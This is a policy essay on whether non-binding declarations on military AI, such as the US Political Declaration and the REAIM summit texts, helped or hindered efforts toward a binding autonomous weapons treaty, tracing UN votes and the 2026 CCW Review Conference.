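The declaration's breadth is also a drawback, because its drafters needed wording that would fit both payroll software and missiles. This helps explain why the word "appropriate" appears so often. Steene and Jenks interpret it as a sliding scale that calls for more rigorous testing and stronger safeguards when the consequences of failure are worse. That is sensible, but it lets each government decide where its own systems belong on the scale. The drafters could have added firmer rules for the most dangerous uses, as the United States had tried to do for nuclear weapons in February 2023.

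### Speed and revision

Governments do not have to ratify a voluntary text, and they can revise it as technology changes. Endorsers of the Political Declaration pledged to refine its measures or add to them, and Steene and Jenks call the Declaration "still only a first step". *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* also describes flexibility for militaries as an advantage of the non-binding form. At the Hague summit, Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, described the US approach as "responsible speed", meaning using AI's benefits while attending to safety and the law of war.

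Wareham answered the point about speed in her March 2023 statement. She said like-minded countries had shown that they could negotiate and adopt strong treaties outside the CCW "in 15 months or less". That is a good reply, because the declaration itself took almost nine months from its launch to its first announced list of endorsers, and the code of conduct, also non-binding, got nowhere in the CCW. The CCW's consensus rule seems to have mattered more than whether a text was binding. The United States avoided that rule by launching its declaration elsewhere, which is roughly what Wareham wanted treaty supporters to do.

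The United States warned that work on autonomous weapons outside the CCW could lead to "fragmentation", and it opposed parallel initiatives that would undermine the expert group. It saw no inconsistency with its own declaration, because the declaration covered more than autonomous weapons. It did have a point about membership. If a treaty's supporters negotiated it alone, they might finish quickly, but the United States, Russia and India would probably not join.

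Easy revision also has a drawback, since it let governments drop the declaration's nuclear clause and its phrase about human judgment. A treaty need not go out of date quickly, because it could define autonomous weapons by what they do. The United States prefers this kind of definition because advances in technology could make a technical one obsolete.

### States that would refuse a treaty

The best argument for voluntary norms is that they can bring in governments that will not accept binding ones. Just Security reports that 80 states attended the Hague summit's closed government meeting and stresses that China endorsed the result. The US declaration also won support beyond US treaty allies. Depp writes that the United States was "largely speaking alone" in February 2023, but that Libya and the Dominican Republic were among the states that endorsed the revised text. More than half of the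 endorsers, however, were European. He calls the declaration a blueprint for a growing consensus and wants the United States to recruit more of its most important military allies.

*The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary by Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, raises the possibility that a binding agreement will not come soon, "if at all". In that case, managing the dangers of military AI may depend on norms that discourage bad behaviour. Harjani points out that the American and Chinese leaders agreed in Lima in 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. They signed no formal agreement, but he thinks their public statement still carries weight.

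Stop Killer Robots calls voluntary measures "wholly inadequate." That may be true, but it does not answer Harjani's argument. If the United States and China will not join a treaty, the coalition has to show that a strong treaty without them would do more good than a weak norm with them. Human Rights Watch's argument that treaties can influence states that don't join through stigma is a better reply, though it is uncertain how far stigma would restrain the largest military powers.

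Just Security noted, though, that Austria, Brazil and South Africa, which favour a ban, had not endorsed the Hague Call to Action, and that Western governments and their partners were largely driving the issue. The Call to Action also gained China's support by requiring little of states. Just Security described it as "relatively unspecific" about concrete measures and considered the US declaration more ambitious.

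### Preparing the ground for law

Some defenders saw voluntary norms as a route to law. Just Security suggested that the summits' agenda could lead to industry standards and national regulation, and eventually to binding international instruments. Denise Garcia, a political scientist who helped shape the Seoul Blueprint, had a similar hope. Northeastern Global News' *World leaders want to rein in military AI applications* describes the aim as building "like-mindedness" among a small group of states and then extending it to the whole UN. In the same interview, Garcia complained that myths repeated in Geneva were delaying a treaty.

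The host governments did not treat the two tracks as rivals either. The Dutch disarmament ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the CCW's expert group, as he notes in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. In November 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea also brought ideas from the summits to the UN General Assembly, where a committee passed their resolution asking the Secretary-General for a report, according to RSIS. This makes it hard to accuse the Dutch government, at least, of using REAIM to avoid the treaty talks.

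Treaty supporters do not deny that non-binding work can prepare law. Stop Killer Robots (2026) wanted measures in the expert group's draft to "become the basis for legal rules", and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) called the draft's structure "a valuable framework". But that draft came from talks with a mandate to work out elements of an instrument, not from the declaration or the summits. Treaty supporters doubt that governments such as the United States would go on to accept binding rules. The United States said in 2024 that states should first clarify existing law and then see "whether any legal gaps exist", so it had not accepted that a treaty would follow.

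Voluntary norms also need people to carry them out. Harjani, a sympathetic critic, was almost as severe on this point as the campaigners. He welcomed the Seoul Blueprint's attention to nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data, but found no guidance on implementation and no institution to support it. RSIS warned that without committed resources, the Blueprint "cannot advance military AI governance". Harjani proposed working groups, each led by one of the five co-hosts, and more money for the Global Commission that the Dutch had set up after the first summit. Countries need such support for legal reviews, for example. Only a few have the capacity to review new weapons, and AI is harder to assess than a missile because the same technology has so many uses.

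## Where the two sides part and what the record shows

Support for a treaty grew after February 2023. It should have stalled or fallen if voluntary norms had drawn governments away from one, as Wareham feared. Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 supporters that month, and Human Rights Watch (2023) reported 90 or more by mid-May. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reported more than 120 two years later, and the count in Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) had reached 130 by August 2026. A change in the campaigners' counting method is unlikely to account for 60 extra countries.

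### Votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly votes show much the same thing, though countries that vote for a resolution don't always support a treaty. In December 2023, 152 countries supported the first resolution on autonomous weapons, 4 opposed it and 11 abstained, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). That resolution only asked the Secretary-General for a report. The second, which drew 166 votes a year later, only set up informal consultations.

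The United States voted for the first resolution and neither opposed nor abstained on the second. It had "vigorously opposed" any order to start negotiations, and the second resolution contained none, so it had less to object to by then. Stop Killer Robots (2024) complained that a few states, most of them with an interest in developing these weapons, had "drastically" lowered the resolution's ambition. So the United States held up a treaty at the General Assembly by bargaining over the text, and did not need a voluntary declaration to do it.

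In 2025, 156 states backed a further resolution, by the count of Stop Killer Robots. The next one, in October 2026, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that it passed the General Assembly's disarmament committee by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. This time the United States voted against, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The same committee's 2024 vote was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. Support therefore held steady while the request became much stronger, although "an instrument" could still mean a non-binding one.

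Some of the strongest supporters of a treaty had also endorsed the Political Declaration. Belgium and Ireland, for example, both endorsed it, but in 2026 they joined Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing that the CCW negotiate a binding protocol within a year.

The United Kingdom is a better example for Wareham. It endorsed the declaration and did not join the 50 states that called for a negotiating mandate in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarizes Guardian reporting. But the United Kingdom had co-sponsored the American draft articles, which created no legal obligations, in May 2023. This was about six months before the United States announced any endorsers of its declaration, so the British preference for non-binding rules came first.

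### The weakened draft

The CCW's expert group finished three years of work on 5 September 2026. The day before, Human Rights Watch had asked governments to preserve provisions meant to keep autonomous weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The final text dropped all four, and the references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026) blamed Russia, the United States and other states for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions.

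Two of those words, "traceable" and "reliable", are awkward for the United States because they are among the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, which fed into the Political Declaration. Human Rights Watch does not say which government asked for which cut. If the United States did want these two words removed, it was recommending standards in a voluntary text that it would not accept in a draft that might become law. That would be discouraging for anyone who hoped the declaration would help lead to a treaty.

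Human Rights Watch still considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. The draft described the weapons in question, affirmed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and restricted systems that cannot comply. By then 76 states wanted to start negotiating, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference about every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. The group of seven wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. NPR reported that the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

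Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots announced its count in a news item, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The coalition's earlier total of 130 covered countries worldwide, including some that do not belong to the CCW, so the new count is not a drop.

Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the majority's proposal shrank. Russia held up the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the text were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not agreed. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody in the room seemed able to explain. Treaty supporters then offered an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

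At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases were removed by 3:30. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. States have until 2028 to do so, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report.

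The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, welcomed "a significant step forward" (statement reproduced in Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). This claim has slight merit, because the expert group's old mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", while the new one is for the instrument itself. But that instrument might still be another voluntary text.

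### Consensus or soft norms?

The consensus rule explains this outcome far better than voluntary norms do. Russia made the decisive objections, and it had endorsed neither the US declaration nor any of the REAIM texts, so it could hardly have been using them as an excuse to object. Under majority voting, 98 supporters would probably have been enough for a negotiating mandate.

The accounts differ on the American role. Løvold says the United States and Russia both gradually weakened the text. But according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans were seeking consensus while Russia filibustered. Both accounts could be true. The United States wanted a weak mandate, and it could be constructive without risking a stronger one because Russia was blocking it.

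There is some evidence for diversion here too. The American proposal for five years of work on guidelines closely resembles what Wareham had warned about, a voluntary process offered in place of a treaty. Bot Mutiny also lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom, France and Germany among the countries that argued for a non-binding agreement. South Korea had hosted one REAIM summit and co-hosted another, but it and Japan had also co-sponsored the non-binding draft articles in May 2023, so their position was not new either.

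The positions of France and Germany are less clear. Two weeks earlier, Bot Mutiny had named both among the 50 states asking for a strict negotiating mandate. They may have been willing to negotiate a protocol but preferred a political agreement, or one of the two reports may be wrong. If they did retreat during the conference, they would be the best example yet of what Wareham feared, but connecting the retreat to the declaration or the summits would still require evidence of their reasons.

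The main opponents had also settled on their position long before 2023. Human Rights Watch (2021) named Russia, India, Israel and the United States as the "primary blockers" of that year's talks. It already warned that the codes of conduct and collections of best practice proposed at the time would "pave the way" for these weapons. Voluntary texts gave some of those governments something to propose but do not seem to have changed what any of them wanted.

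The consensus rule is only part of the explanation, because treaty supporters did not have to stay under it. In its August briefing, Stop Killer Robots pointed to Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a group of states propose a protocol in writing. If a majority of the parties agree, at least 65 of them, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to every country. The 70 parties that wanted negotiations in September were already enough. They could also have negotiated outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines. Instead, they chose to spend the week trying to bring in Russia and the United States, and gave up most of what they wanted in the attempt.

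Human Rights Watch had changed its mind about the CCW as a forum. Human Rights Watch (2022) judged a binding instrument unlikely there, citing the lack of a common purpose, the consensus rule, the absence of deadlines, and threats to inclusivity. By 2024 it was calling negotiations in the CCW "impossible", and that August it urged states to move to another forum. But in 2026 it asked for a CCW mandate.

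The change was reasonable, since the United States had kept a mandate out of the General Assembly's 2024 resolution and the CCW now had a draft with majority support. But the earlier assessment proved more accurate. Three of the four problems returned in November, and only the lack of a deadline had eased. Even inclusivity caused a row, when Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of countries that are not CCW members. Afterwards the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, reached the same conclusion Human Rights Watch had in 2022. The title of its statement, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), continues, "We must take the issue elsewhere."

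### American commitments since 2024

It is harder to tell whether voluntary norms restrain anyone. The United States wrote the declaration but took most of it from existing Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon following its own rules on testing and senior review does not show that the declaration had any effect. Better evidence would be another government changing or dropping a weapon after endorsing the declaration, but no such case is publicly known.

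Another sign that a norm works could be that it holds when a government wants to loosen its rules. In January 2026, a new Pentagon AI strategy memo told officials to require AI companies to let the department use their models for any lawful purpose. Human Rights Watch says the memo "apparently" dropped the requirement for human judgment over the use of force. That qualifier is necessary because the requirement is in Directive 3000.09, which the memo did not cancel, and leaving a rule out of a strategy document does not repeal it.

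But if the Pentagon did abandon the requirement, accusing it of breaking the Political Declaration would be difficult, because the drafters dropped the phrase about human judgment in the November 2023 revision. A government could follow the remaining text and still delegate a great deal to machines.

The war with Iran raises the same difficulty. The US military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, according to media investigations that Bot Mutiny cites via the Guardian. That is one every 3.6 seconds across the whole force. Many officers may work at once, so the rate doesn't show how long each spends on a target, but it suggests heavy pressure on the people doing the checking. The declaration does not address pace. It calls for training against automation bias, but outsiders have no right to check whether it works.

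Wareham's phrase "no restraint" is still unproven as a claim about behaviour. The more defensible criticism is that the declaration's wording makes it nearly impossible to show a violation, which also means its defenders cannot show that it works.

### The A Coruña summit

The third REAIM summit, in Spain in February 2026, weakened the case for voluntary norms more than any of the campaigners' statements did. Its text, the A Coruña Declaration, affirms human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encourages clear chains of command, testing and training. About 35 of the 85 governments that attended endorsed it at the summit, far fewer than had endorsed the Hague and Seoul texts. The United States and China did not endorse it.

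Neither government was willing to accept even this nonbinding text, which undercuts the best argument for voluntary norms, that they can bring in powers that would refuse a treaty.

The summit is also evidence against the idea that these texts offer convenient cover. A government that wanted to avoid a treaty while appearing responsible should have been happy to sign, but the United States refused in February and then voted openly against negotiations in October. Wareham's description fitted the United States well in 2023, when it made some effort to look constructive, but fits less well now.

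Informal understandings between the great powers may survive the decline of the summits. According to Bot Mutiny, the United States said during the week of the Review Conference that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. The wording is surprising because American diplomats had resisted the word "control" for years. But the two governments published no commitment that anyone could hold them to, and the United States remained reluctant to accept a treaty.

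### Landmines and cluster munitions

Wareham's alternative was a treaty that willing states would negotiate without waiting for the rest. She was right that such countries had done this "in 15 months or less." In October 1996, Canada challenged governments to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines by the end of the following year. They adopted the text in Oslo in September 1997 and signed it in Ottawa that December. Norway began the cluster munitions process in February 2007, and governments adopted that convention in Dublin in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch used the same figure in November 2026, when she dismissed the American request for five years.

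Both treaties were quick because their supporters refused to let the holdouts set the terms. In 1997 the United States asked for exceptions, including one for its mines in Korea, and walked out of the Oslo talks when it did not get them. The United States, Russia and China have never joined either treaty. An autonomous weapons treaty could probably move as quickly, but only if its supporters were willing to go ahead without those three countries.

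The mine ban did influence the United States for a time. American forces have used almost no anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War. In 2014 President Barack Obama limited their use to the Korean peninsula, which brought American policy close to the treaty's terms everywhere else. Human Rights Watch means this kind of influence when it argues that treaties affect states outside them. But Trump lifted the limits in 2020. President Joe Biden restored them in 2022, then sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending it anti-personnel mines in 2024. Russia has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine, with no sign that stigma held it back.

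The treaties have also since lost members. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, the first country to do so. That year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Ukraine could not leave, because a country at war remains bound until the fighting ends. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not allow.

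This is a serious problem for Wareham's precedents, because the same governments have hesitated over autonomous weapons. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine all abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution. A country that expects to fight Russia will not readily give up a weapon that Russia keeps, and autonomous drones may matter more to its defence than mines do. Such drones are also easier to get than most advanced weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can buy or even build some of them.

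But more than 150 countries remain in the Mine Ban Treaty, and those that left had to give formal notice, state their reasons and wait six months. The United States stopped supporting the REAIM texts simply by not endorsing the next one. A treaty makes leaving slower and more embarrassing, which is an advantage over a voluntary norm even if some countries still leave.

A treaty on autonomous weapons might also start with more military powers than the mine ban did. According to Bot Mutiny, European and NATO states, including Ukraine, expressed support or willingness for a new protocol in November 2026, as did China and Iran. Some of them probably committed themselves to little by doing so, since everyone knew that Russia would object. Negotiations outside the CCW would show how much of that willingness was sincere.
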